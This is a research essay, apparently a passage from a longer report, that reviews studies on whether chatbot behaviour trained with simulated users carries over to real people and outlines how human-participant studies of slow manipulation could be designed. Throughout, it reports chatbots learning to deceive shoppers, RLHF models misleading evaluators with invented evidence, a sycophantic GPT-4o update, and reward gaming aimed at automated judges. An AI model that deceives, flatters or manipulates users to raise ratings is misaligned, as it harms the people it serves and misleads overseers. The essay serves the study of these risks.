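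## Does behaviour trained on simulated users carry over to real people?

Some behaviour trained on simulated users carries over to real people, depending on the simulator. In the most careful experiment so far, people liked an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator no better than an untrained one, but they preferred an assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator. That experiment measured helpfulness, and there is less evidence about harm. One small study found that a chatbot that had learned to mislead simulated shoppers also misled real ones, but no one seems to have tested whether slow manipulation like Bob's carries over.

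A chatbot may behave with real people as it learned to with simulated users, and its behaviour may also affect them in the same way. The first can happen without the second. For example, a chatbot that learned to recommend heroin to dependent simulated users could recommend it to a real person, who might be appalled and never come back instead of giving the chatbot a high rating.

### One assistant, four simulated users

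In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues trained copies of one small assistant, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, in conversations of up to five turns. After each conversation, two language models scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average was its reward. The judges were given the user's goal, but the assistant had to find it out. Only the simulated user changed, while the judges, scoring instructions and training algorithm stayed the same. The experiment therefore varied the transition model but not the feedback model.

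All four simulators started from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Three were role-playing simulators. The first wrote every message itself, the second used a real user's opening message, and the third did the same but was also assigned a random manner, such as being impatient or typing carelessly. The fourth also used real opening messages, but was fine-tuned on users' messages from about 269,000 WildChat conversations.

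The researchers first compared the assistants on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests to chatbots. Each request comes with a checklist of what a good reply should do. Three language models not used in training checked the replies against it. The assistant that satisfied more of the checklist won the comparison, and a tie counted as half a win.

The researchers then recruited 283 people to write a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement with an assistant's help. Participants chose a subject from a list. Each conversation lasted at least five turns. At each turn, participants saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side and picked the better one, and the conversation continued from that reply. At least 90 people compared each pair of assistants.

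| Simulator used in training | Wins over the untrained assistant, WildBench | Wins over the untrained assistant, people |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Role-playing, real opening messages | 59.9% | Not tested |
| Role-playing, real openings and varied manners | 61.3% | Not tested |
| Fine-tuned, real opening messages | 68.4% | 58.1% |

Training with the basic role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, but made no detectable difference with people, where the margin of error was about four percentage points. Training with the fine-tuned simulator produced a modest but clear improvement with people. When people compared the two trained assistants directly, they chose the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 57.3% of the time.

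The human study doesn't show how much of this advantage came from fine-tuning the simulator. It compared assistants trained with two simulators, and only the fine-tuned one used real opening messages. People never tried an assistant trained with a simulator that used real openings without fine-tuning. On WildBench, that assistant improved less than the one whose simulator had both, so fine-tuning probably mattered too.

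The choice of writing tasks may also have favoured the fine-tuned simulator. On WildBench, its advantage over the basic role-playing simulator was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 percentage points on the checklist, with no clear difference in maths or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that a maths answer depends mostly on solving the problem, while a good story depends on working out what the user wants. Participants often described the better assistant's writing as more personal and natural. The behaviour that carried over mostly concerned how the assistant deals with people, as manipulation does.

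However, the side-by-side design makes the study less informative about slow influence. Participants could switch between the two assistants' replies at every turn, so neither assistant controlled a whole conversation. If the choices were independent, an assistant whose replies were chosen 58% of the time would have written all of the first four replies in only about 11% of its conversations. An assistant that spent three turns building someone's trust would usually have been interrupted by the other assistant's reply.

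### Do larger simulators help?

Using a stronger model in the role-playing simulator hardly improved the assistants trained with it. Suh and colleagues replaced the simulator's 14-billion-parameter model with each of two newer ones, of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The assistants trained with these satisfied 57.5% and 59.2% of WildBench's checklist items, compared with 57.7% for the original. The researchers report no statistically significant gain, but there may have been a small one, because in one of their comparisons the assistant trained with the 32-billion model beat the one trained with the newer 14-billion model 53.3% of the time, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

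Assistants trained with larger fine-tuned simulators did better. With simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, they satisfied 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the items. Most of the improvement came with the largest simulator, whose assistant beat the one trained with the 14-billion-parameter simulator 56.8% of the time.

Suh and colleagues suspect that a stronger general model writes more fluently but no more like a person, whereas a larger fine-tuned model better predicts what real users write. The larger fine-tuned simulators did predict unseen users' messages better. If the same holds for manipulation, a company with a large model and many recorded conversations could train a more helpful assistant, but a chatbot would also learn better from its simulator which manipulative tactics work. All of these comparisons used WildBench, so it isn't certain that people would notice the difference.

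### Testing with unfamiliar simulators

A researcher who can't afford a human study can at least test an assistant with simulators it didn't train with. Suh and colleagues tested every combination of assistant and simulator. They also added a second fine-tuned simulator, trained on later WildChat conversations with different versions of ChatGPT. The table shows the average score out of 100. Scores are comparable only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to satisfy than others.

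| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with role-playing, real openings | Trained with role-playing, varied manners | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing, real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing, varied manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
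| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored highest in every row, including with the three role-playing simulators that weren't used in its training. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator scored within 0.2 points of it when both were tested with that simulator, but 9.6 points lower when both were tested with the fine-tuned one. A developer who tested the two assistants only with the basic role-playing simulator would have thought them about equally good.

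*UserRL* illustrates the same risk. Qian and colleagues found that models trained with GPT-4o as the simulated user generally scored higher than models trained with the cheaper Qwen3-32B. But GPT-4o was also the simulated user in the test, and the researchers think the models' familiarity with it probably explains their advantage.

Suh and colleagues recommend testing across simulators as a practical substitute for testing with people. In their study, this method ranked the assistants in the right order but overrated one of them. The assistant trained with the basic role-playing simulator beat the untrained one by 12 points even when tested with the fine-tuned simulators, but people had no preference between the two. One likely reason is that the test used different simulated users but the same judges as in training. If the assistant had learned to write in a way that these two judges rewarded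 but people didn't care about, it would have scored well with any simulated user.

The same weakness would matter more in a manipulation study. If a researcher found that a chatbot's flattery raised ratings with nine simulators, but one feedback model supplied all the ratings, the result could reflect that model's tendency to rate flattery highly.

Suh and colleagues build on a 2019 study in which Micah Carroll and others trained AI agents to play the cooperative cooking game Overcooked with a model that imitated human players. These agents then coordinated well with real people. Agents that train only with each other can settle on conventions that no human partner understands.

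### Why the gap grows during a conversation

Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator to the one trained on role-playing with real openings. When the fine-tuned simulator was the user, both assistants' scores declined as conversations got longer, but the score of the assistant trained with role-playing declined faster. Both scores stayed about level when a role-playing simulator was the user.

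The fine-tuned simulator withholds information and asks ambiguous questions, as real users do, so its follow-up messages are harder to answer. An assistant trained only on clear, cooperative follow-ups does worse on them. Its poor answer then leads to a message even less like the assistant's training data, and the mistakes accumulate.

Suppose one assistant misunderstands 5% of messages and another 10%, and neither ever recovers from a misunderstanding. After one turn, 5% and 10% of their conversations have gone wrong, a gap of 5 percentage points. After five turns, the figures are 23% and 41%, and the gap is 18 points.

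Part of the growing gap could also come from which users stayed in the conversation. Simulated users could leave early, and the researchers averaged scores separately for conversations of each length. If satisfied users leave first, the longest conversations will contain a larger share of dissatisfied users, and the two assistants may be left with different kinds of users.

The human study avoids this problem, since every participant had at least five turns. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator also tended to win more often in later turns there, although the figures for single turns are noisy. Accumulated mistakes probably explain less of that trend, because replies that participants rejected disappeared from the conversation.

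A fine-tuned simulator's mistakes build up over a conversation, especially once training has changed the assistant and conversations no longer resemble the recorded ones. In an appendix, Suh and colleagues suggest starting from points within real conversations and simulating only a few turns from there. They acknowledge that an assistant trained this way may not learn strategies that take longer to be rewarded, such as asking a clarifying question, so short simulations could miss the behaviour that long-horizon researchers want to study.

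Slow manipulation also takes longer to be rewarded. Short simulations would keep the users realistic but remove most of the later ratings that could reward the assistant for influencing them. Starting the simulation late in a recorded conversation wouldn't solve this, because the recorded assistant hadn't tried to influence the user in the earlier turns. A testbed for slow manipulation therefore needs long stretches of simulated conversation, where the simulator is least reliable.

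All four simulators used the same five-turn limit, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of horizon length. The researchers also trained assistants on single replies to recorded conversations, but this removes both the simulator and the later turns, so a difference between the two methods couldn't be attributed to the horizon alone.

### Models that did better with people

Qian and colleagues report an apparently opposite result. They tested two of their trained models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, in guessing games, and the models did better with real people than with GPT-4o as the user.

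In one game, the model has to work out what the user is thinking of. On 41 test puzzles, the smaller model succeeded 61% of the time with GPT-4o as the user and 78% with people, while the larger model succeeded 56% and 78% of the time. In the other game, the model asks questions to uncover the hidden twist in a strange story. The smaller model scored 0.18 with GPT-4o and 0.30 with people.

The conversations suggest an explanation. GPT-4o usually answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while people treated the game as a joint effort and gave hints. One person, for example, told the model that the event happened in the past, but not that long ago.

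These results don't show that the training carried over, because Qian and colleagues don't report how an untrained model did with people. With GPT-4o as the user, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model solved 20 of the 41 puzzles and the trained one solved 25. The trained model solved seven more when people replaced GPT-4o, but an untrained model might have benefited from the hints just as much.

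The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Qian and colleagues tested the same model with simulated users and with people, which shows whether people make the task easier. Suh and colleagues varied the model's training and tested the results with people, which shows whether the training helped. A model can do better with people than with a simulator even if training with the simulator did not help it.

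Whether people make a task easier depends on the task. In a guessing game, the person knows the answer and wants the model to find it. In customer service, the same agent did worse with people than with leading commercial models playing the customer. The studies also measured different things, such as whether a puzzle was solved or whether a blog post pleased its author. Neither result shows how people respond to a chatbot that is working against their interests. Someone who offers hints in a game may well argue back when a chatbot tries to separate her from her friends.

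### The newest simulators

Assistants trained with the two simulators published in October 2026 improved, but the reported improvements were measured using other language models. Phan and colleagues trained agents with *MIMESIS* and tested them on nine other simulators, and Naous and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro check their assistants' replies against WildBench's checklists.

Naous and colleagues compared their simulator's ratings with those of real people, using the tutoring and writing conversations that Dou and colleagues had collected. The correlation was 0.38 to 0.40, depending on model size, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for general models playing the user. This tests the simulator as a rater but doesn't show whether people would prefer an assistant trained on its ratings.

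Their experiment is also a reason for caution about Suh and colleagues' main finding. Both teams compared a fine-tuned simulator with a role-playing one, used real opening messages for both, and tested the assistants on WildBench. The table shows the percentage of checklist items the assistants satisfied when a separate model supplied the reward.

| Study | Untrained | Trained with role-playing | Trained with fine-tuned |
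|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 51.1 | 56.6 | 61.5 |
| Naous and colleagues | 28.8 | 39.8 | 40.6 |

In the first study, training with the role-playing simulator produced about half as much improvement as training with the fine-tuned one. In the second, it produced 93% as much. Naous and colleagues describe their results as consistent with the earlier ones, and the fine-tuned simulator did better in both studies, but its advantage was small in the second. They used smaller simulators and a smaller assistant, and rewarded each turn separately instead of scoring the whole conversation. Any of these changes could explain the difference. The benefit of a realistic simulator may therefore depend on the rest of the training, and only one of the two studies tested that benefit with people.

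Phan and colleagues also used the simulated user's private thoughts to train the agent. The simulator, *MIMESIS*, writes down a thought before each message, such as a need that the user hasn't mentioned. A separate model turns these thoughts and the user's next message into short notes on how the agent could have replied better, and training uses the notes as well as the task reward. Adding the notes raised the average score across the nine test users from 29.5 to 31.1. It also lets the agent learn from reactions that a real user would never have typed, which could include what makes someone feel guilty or flattered. Whether such lessons would apply to real people depends on how closely the simulated thoughts resemble theirs.

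### Which harmful tactics would carry over?

None of this research trained a manipulative model, so its findings apply to manipulation only by analogy. The most reasonable conclusion is that tactics fitted to one simulator's quirks will often fail on people, but tactics that rely on something people and simulators share may work on both.

Repeating one sentence swayed the simpler simulated people in Moore and colleagues' tests, but a chatbot that learned to do this would probably just annoy real people. The booking chatbot's lie is more likely to carry over, because real customers can't see the error message either. A chatbot can learn that lie even if the simulator models human psychology poorly. Slow influence over what someone wants depends most on the simulator's accuracy, because the simulator has to be right about whether people give in, keep using the chatbot, remain changed and come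 to regret it.

In a small test by Phan and colleagues, persuasion training carried over to a new simulator for one agent but not for another. The agents' training included the persuasion task from *UserRL*, and they were tested on it with Ditto-8B, a simulator none of them had trained with. The untrained agent scored 50.4, the agent trained with GPT-5.5 scored 42.5, and the agent trained with *MIMESIS* scored 63.5. With only 42 test cases, the GPT-5.5 agent's drop below the untrained agent could easily be chance. The 21-point difference between the two trained agents is harder to dismiss, but it comes from a single test user, which was also a language model.

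If this pattern is general, a test with people could be falsely reassuring. Suppose researchers train a chatbot to manipulate a role-playing simulator and find that its tactics don't work on people. This would show that the simulator is poor training for manipulating people, but a chatbot trained with a better simulator, or with real customers, might still learn tactics that work.

A fine-tuned simulator's training data may contain few examples of how people react to manipulation. Suh and colleagues used a simulator trained on people's conversations with GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, excluding those that automatic filters had marked as toxic. Those assistants presumably seldom tried to make anyone feel guilty for leaving, so the data would include few reactions to that tactic.

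Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment is the closest to a direct test. A chatbot trained on simulated shoppers' immediate ratings learned to deceive, and it also misled real people. They regretted their decisions far more often with it than with a chatbot trained on judgements made after the outcome.

The harm therefore carried over to real people, but deception barely raised their ratings of the chatbot, even before they learned the outcome. A developer who saw only those early ratings would have had no reason to choose or reject the deceptive chatbot.

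This experiment had real participants, a comparison group and a chatbot that had learned deception from a simulator. It also varied the horizon in one sense, by changing whether the rating came before or after the outcome. But the replies were prewritten, so the chatbot couldn't adapt to the person, and the lie worked within a single conversation. The experiment doesn't show whether a chatbot trained over more turns would learn to build up influence that is rewarded later.

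### Training on real people's approval

Two older cases show what can happen when training uses human feedback instead of simulated users. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training chatbots on people's preferences. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text or written a correct computer program.

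After the training, the models were no better at the tasks but more convincing. People's false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accepted as right, rose by 24.1% on the questions and 18.3% on the programs. On the questions, the models had learned to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, though nobody had asked them to.

Because the experiment compared the models with themselves before training, it is good evidence that optimising for approval can produce behaviour that deceives real people. But the models weren't trained with simulated users, and the experiment didn't vary the horizon. The evaluators also judged answers under time pressure, and they had little at stake, unlike someone whom a chatbot talks out of seeing a doctor.

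The second case involved ordinary users. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. According to the company's account, *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

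The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also said that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that the chatbot's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. Williams and colleagues' simulated users rewarded the same kind of agreement, and their chatbot also used notes about each user.

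Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy. The user trial had a comparison group, but it measured whether people liked the chatbot, and an overly agreeable chatbot can do well on that.

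The episode shows that a chatbot can become harmfully agreeable in real use after training that includes people's ratings. It can't show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI released several changes together and didn't publish a version that left out only the ratings. The company also didn't measure how many people acted on bad advice.

OpenAI wrote in its first statement about the update that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. If so, the horizon was too short, as in the clickbait example, and counting later reactions might have made the chatbot less sycophantic. But OpenAI published no comparison with a model trained on longer-term feedback, so this explanation remains the company's interpretation.

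## What would a study with human participants have to show?

That depends on what the researchers want to conclude. The worry that longer-horizon training makes AI manipulate people, as tested with simulated users, contains four claims:

- *Transfer.* A chatbot trained on simulated users changes what real people choose.
- *Horizon.* A chatbot trained with a longer horizon changes their choices more than one trained with a shorter horizon.
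- *Prediction.* The simulator predicted how large these changes would be.
- *Discovery.* Training on real people's feedback would find the same tactics.

To test the transfer claim, researchers can stop training the chatbot and randomly assign people to talk either to it or to the version from before training. If the chatbot kept learning from the participants, researchers couldn't tell what it had learned from the simulator. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* ran this kind of comparison with 283 people, but measured only which replies they preferred. Testing the horizon claim requires trained chatbots that differ only in their horizon, such as those from the credit-window experiment. To test the prediction claim, researchers must write down the simulator's forecasts before they collect any data, and to test the discovery claim, they must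 train a chatbot on conversations with people.

Any of these claims can fail while another holds. For example, Liang and colleagues' deceptive chatbot misled real shoppers, but training on the shoppers' ratings would have done little to reinforce deception.

### Four groups with equal turns

A study of the first two claims needs at least four groups: people who talk to no AI, people who talk to the untrained chatbot, people who talk to a short-horizon chatbot and people who talk to a long-horizon chatbot. The untrained chatbot is needed to separate the effect of the training from the effect of talking to a chatbot at all. For example, if people's preferences move by 10 points out of 100 with the long-horizon chatbot, 9 with the untrained chatbot and 0 with no AI, training added only 1 point. The group without AI is needed because preferences also change for other reasons over several weeks.

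*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial that is a good model for these groups. Every other day, 1,364 people in the United States discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or used no chatbot. People with the sycophantic chatbot became almost as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap between the two was 0.37 points smaller than in the neutral group, on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their social life than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people.

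Ibrahim and colleagues used prompts to create the three styles, and the trial lasted three weeks for every participant, so it shows an effect of sycophancy but does not test the effect of the training horizon. The chatbots also had no memory of earlier conversations. A study of influence that builds up over weeks would have to give the chatbot a memory so that it could follow up on what it had started.

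Researchers also have to decide what the control group does instead of talking to a chatbot. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), the control group played word games. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a set of nine experiments by Google DeepMind with 10,101 people, the control group read cards that argued for one side. The cards were surprisingly effective on health, where people who read them were more likely to become more convinced of their initial view than people who talked to a chatbot that had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate. The same chatbot might have looked persuasive if the control group had done something less persuasive than reading the cards.

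Participants who have the same number of turns with two chatbots may still read much more text from one of them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The models wrote 294 words per reply, while champion debaters wrote 54. Even after the debaters had practised against the AI, it moved people's views 4.1 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale. This advantage disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed.

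A chatbot that had only learned to write longer replies might therefore look more manipulative. Researchers could cap reply length, or add a group that talks to a chatbot without the longer-horizon training that is instructed to write just as much.

A fixed number of turns also prevents people from leaving, and leaving may be their best defence. The researchers could repeat the experiment with people who can leave whenever they like, and still ask those who leave for their final ratings. If the analysis omitted those ratings, the most off-putting chatbot could look the most persuasive, because only the people it hadn't put off would be counted.

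Testing the horizon claim also requires several training runs for each horizon, as in the credit-window experiment. Suppose the effects of chatbots with the same horizon vary around their average by 0.1 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how much people's answers differ). A study with one chatbot per horizon couldn't show whether a difference of 0.2 standard deviations came from the horizon or from chance differences between training runs, even with a million participants. With ten chatbots per horizon and plenty of participants for each chatbot, the study could reliably detect a difference of about 0.13.

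### What should the researchers measure?

The simplest measure is a preference rating before and after the conversation, and it should record the direction of any change. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (CHI 2026), Jiang, Guo and colleagues had people debate a controversial topic with a chatbot that took the opposite side, and reported how far each person's opinion moved, regardless of direction. People who only read an opposing statement moved by 0.75 points on a five-point scale. Those who debated a chatbot moved by 0.87, or by 0.93 if it knew personal details about them, but neither increase was statistically significant.

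This measure counts people who move away from the chatbot's view as influenced, just like those it persuades. Random changes in people's answers also no longer cancel out. With about 83 people per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.43 standard deviations, so it is weak evidence that people resist chatbots.

The chatbots in that study changed their position more than the people did, by 1.19 points without personal details and 1.48 with them. They mostly moved towards the user's view. A chatbot that manipulates simulated users might likewise give up when a real person argues back, so researchers should check whether it still uses the tactics it learned.

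#### Choices that cost something

People may change an opinion without acting on it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, people who talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more on average, and people who talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more.

Few people would call it manipulation when someone gives 21 pence to a children's charity after hearing facts about its work. A study of manipulation needs a choice that goes against participants' interests but does them very little harm. The Google DeepMind experiments came closer to this, since participants could risk a small bonus on an investment strategy or give it up for a trial of a food supplement. The chatbots made people more likely to risk the money. On health, the groups differed in their beliefs but not significantly in what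 they did, which is a good reason to measure both beliefs and behavior.

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested clearly harmful but hypothetical choices. Their 233 participants chose among one good option and three bad ones for an imaginary person, before and after talking to a chatbot. In emotional dilemmas, such as a conflict with a friend, participants switched to a bad option in 42% of cases if the chatbot had a hidden goal and 13% if it was neutral. Giving the chatbot with the hidden goal a list of psychological tactics made no difference to its rate. Participants had nothing to lose, so they may have followed the advice more casually than they would in their own lives.

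A study would have to measure what people do, not just count manipulative messages. Google DeepMind's researchers looked for eight manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt and false urgency, in the conversations about public policy. The techniques appeared in 30.3% of replies when the chatbot was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal, yet both versions changed people's beliefs about equally often. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less belief change. The techniques were also more common when a language model played the participant than when a real person took part, so counting them in simulated conversations could exaggerate how manipulative a chatbot will be with real users.

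Another useful outcome is whether people keep using the chatbot when nobody pays them to. The companion chatbot study checked how many participants still used the chatbot or played the word games four weeks after the study ended. A similar check would show whether a long-horizon chatbot had made people more dependent on it.

#### Weeks later

Slow manipulation achieves little if its effects fade quickly. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants for their opinions again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. About 4.5 months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation.

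Unlike the belief studies, these results measure forgetting over months, but one follow-up can't show how quickly the effect faded. If it faded at a steady rate over the ten months, it halved about every 3.6 months. It could also have lost most of its strength in the first week and then levelled off. Several follow-ups, perhaps after a day, a week, a month and three months, would distinguish these patterns and give designers a realistic forgetting rate for their simulated users.

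Follow-ups are expensive because small effects take large samples to detect. An effect of 1.9 points requires about 46 times as many people as one of 12.9 points.

#### The person's own verdict

Some people will be glad that a chatbot changed their preferences, as Diana was after she started exercising. Researchers should therefore tell participants what the chatbot was trained to do, show them the conversation again, and ask whether they want to keep the new preference.

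Asking participants whether an AI manipulated them is much less informative before they know what it was doing. In Sabour and colleagues' financial scenarios, 87% of people found the chatbot with a hidden goal helpful, and only 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people thought it had lied.

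The explanation could itself make people feel manipulated. To allow for this, researchers could first truthfully tell everyone who had used a chatbot that some of the chatbots had learned to influence their users. They would then ask whether people wanted their old preferences back, and only afterward reveal which chatbot each person had used. If people who had talked to the untrained chatbot also wanted their old preferences back, the explanation would have caused some of the regret.

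### Would real feedback teach the same tactics?

The discovery claim is the hardest to test. Researchers would have to repeat the training cycle with ratings from people instead of simulated users. They would train some copies of the chatbot on immediate ratings only, others on both immediate and later ratings, and a third set on ratings from unrelated conversations as a control.

This would take a great many conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues collected about 19,000 in seven months, and most of these were with human persuaders or with AI systems that never changed. Williams and colleagues prepared about four times as many opening prompts for therapy-talk.

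People seem to rate flattering chatbots more highly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic chatbot for eight rounds. On seven-point scales, those with the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to make amends. They still rated its replies 9% higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 54.6% of 500 people chose to continue with a sycophantic chatbot after trying it and two other styles.

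A chatbot trained on such ratings would probably become more sycophantic, but Cheng and colleagues didn't train one. Flattery also pleases people immediately, so their experiment can't show whether training would teach a chatbot to influence people in ways that annoy them at first but are rewarded later.

Researchers could test part of the discovery claim without training a model. A chatbot could send a randomly chosen half of its users one scripted message early in the conversation, such as a harmless but slightly pushy suggestion to try a new way of planning the day. Researchers could then compare the two halves' ratings to estimate the message's break-even horizon with real people, as they could with simulated users.

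At the horizons tested, training on people's ratings would favour the message only if later gains in ratings made up for an initial loss. Even then, the model would still have to produce the tactic by chance during training.

The human trials described here that measured influence all used prompts to produce their chatbots' behaviour, so none fully tests any of the four claims. The table shows which claim each trial comes closest to testing.

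| Trial | What the researchers compared | Closest claim | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI and expert human persuaders | Transfer | A chatbot trained on simulated users |
| Google DeepMind | Chatbots with a hidden goal and one-sided cards | Transfer | A chatbot trained on simulated users |
| Sabour and colleagues | Manipulative and neutral chatbots | Transfer | The training, and real consequences |
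| Jiang and colleagues | Opinionated chatbots and a written statement | Transfer | The training, and the direction of opinion change |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Three chatbot styles and no AI, over three weeks | Horizon | Chatbots trained with different horizons |
| Cheng and colleagues | Sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots | Discovery | Training on the participants' ratings |

No trial in the table compares a simulator's forecast with what people did, so the prediction claim doesn't appear.

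### How many people would it take?

If only a few people are susceptible, a study of the general population would have to be enormous. To compare the averages of two groups, the usual formula for the number of people needed in each is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / effect²,

where the effect is in standard deviations. The 1.96 corresponds to a significance level of 5%, which means that a study of a chatbot with no effect would wrongly report one 5% of the time. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, which means that a study of a chatbot with a real effect of this size would detect it 80% of the time. The top of the fraction comes to 15.68.

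Suppose a chatbot shifts the preferences of susceptible people by 0.5 standard deviations and doesn't affect anyone else. If 2% of participants are susceptible, as in Williams and colleagues' most lopsided simulation, the average effect is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 standard deviations. The study needs 15.68/0.01² = 156,800 people per group, or about 627,000 for all four groups. If every participant is susceptible, it needs 15.68/0.5², or about 63 people per group.

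| Susceptible participants | Average effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.01 | 156,800 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 6,272 |
| 25% | 0.125 | 1,004 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 251 |
| 100% | 0.5 | 63 |

These figures are for comparing a chatbot with no influence. Testing the claim about longer-horizon training requires comparing two chatbots, and the difference between their effects is probably smaller. If a short-horizon chatbot shifts susceptible people by 0.3 standard deviations and a long-horizon one shifts them by 0.5, the study needs 392 people per group when everyone is susceptible and 980,000 per group when only 2% are.

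Collecting ratings before the conversation reduces the number of participants needed, because these ratings explain much of the difference between people afterwards. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first reduces the required sample by 64%, from 156,800 per group to about 56,000. Each group would still need more than five times as many people as took part in all of the Google DeepMind experiments together. Looking for a wider spread of opinions instead of a higher average doesn't help, since a half-point shift in 2% of people increases the variance by only about 0.5%.

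#### Finding the susceptible in advance

Screening for susceptible people would reduce the number of participants needed by far more, but nobody knows how to do it. Suppose a questionnaire identifies 80% of susceptible people and wrongly selects 10% of everyone else. Of 1,000 people, it selects 16 of the 20 who are susceptible and 98 of the 980 who aren't, so 14% of those selected are susceptible. The study would then need about 3,200 people per group, and the researchers would have to screen about 28,000 per group to find them.

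Existing research is little help in writing such a questionnaire. Sabour and colleagues found only a weak link between low self-esteem and making harmful financial choices. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophancy had similar effects after they accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and concluded that anyone could be susceptible. If they are right, more people are at risk than the 2% scenario assumes, and a study would need fewer participants.

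Researchers could instead test who changes their mind. Everyone would first talk to a chatbot that argued for something harmless, and only those whose views moved a lot would take part in the main experiment. About half of the people in Moore and colleagues' largest group barely moved, so this could exclude many participants cheaply. But some people would qualify by chance, because they were careless with the rating scale or happened to hear an argument they liked. Before relying on this method, researchers would need to check whether the same people are easily moved on different topics and different days.

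### Putting the simulator's predictions on record

To support the prediction claim, the researchers should *preregister* the simulator's forecasts by putting them in a public, dated record before the experiment starts. The forecasts should cover the average shift in each group, how many people will shift a lot, and how much of the shift will remain at each follow-up.

If researchers chose a simulator after seeing the human results, they would very likely find one that fits. For example, three language models, four prompts and three ways of measuring the change would give them 36 versions to choose from. If each had an independent 5% chance of matching the human result by luck, at least one would match 84% of the time. The real versions would not be independent, but researchers would still be tempted to pick one that matched.

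The researchers should test the simulator's forecasts for several chatbots, including an honest persuader, a flatterer and one that only repeats its claim. If they tested only one, a simulator that always predicts a small change would look accurate whenever the real change was small. Testing several also shows whether the simulator ranks them correctly, which is harder to do by luck. A simulator that ranks at random has a one-in-two chance of ordering two chatbots correctly and a one-in-120 chance with five. Moore and colleagues found that different simulators ranked the same persuaders differently, so a simulator's ranking needs to be checked against human results.

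A simulator can also rank chatbots correctly but be badly wrong about the size of their effects. Suppose it predicts shifts of 4, 8 and 12 points and people shift by 1, 2 and 3. The ranking is correct, but every effect is a quarter of the predicted size. If the simulator overestimates gains in ratings by the same factor, it will put the break-even horizon far too low. With a first-turn loss of 2 points, a 50% chance of success and no forgetting, influence would bring a net gain from 6 turns in the simulator but only from 18 turns with people.

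The simulator should also predict better than simpler methods do. Across 13 groups in Hackenburg and colleagues' first two studies, the average number of checkable factual claims per conversation explained 89% of the differences in persuasion. If counting claims predicts an AI's effect on opinions as well as the simulator does, the simulator adds little to that prediction. It might still help predict the effect of flattery or guilt, which a count of factual claims would miss.

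### Consent and the Zurich experiment

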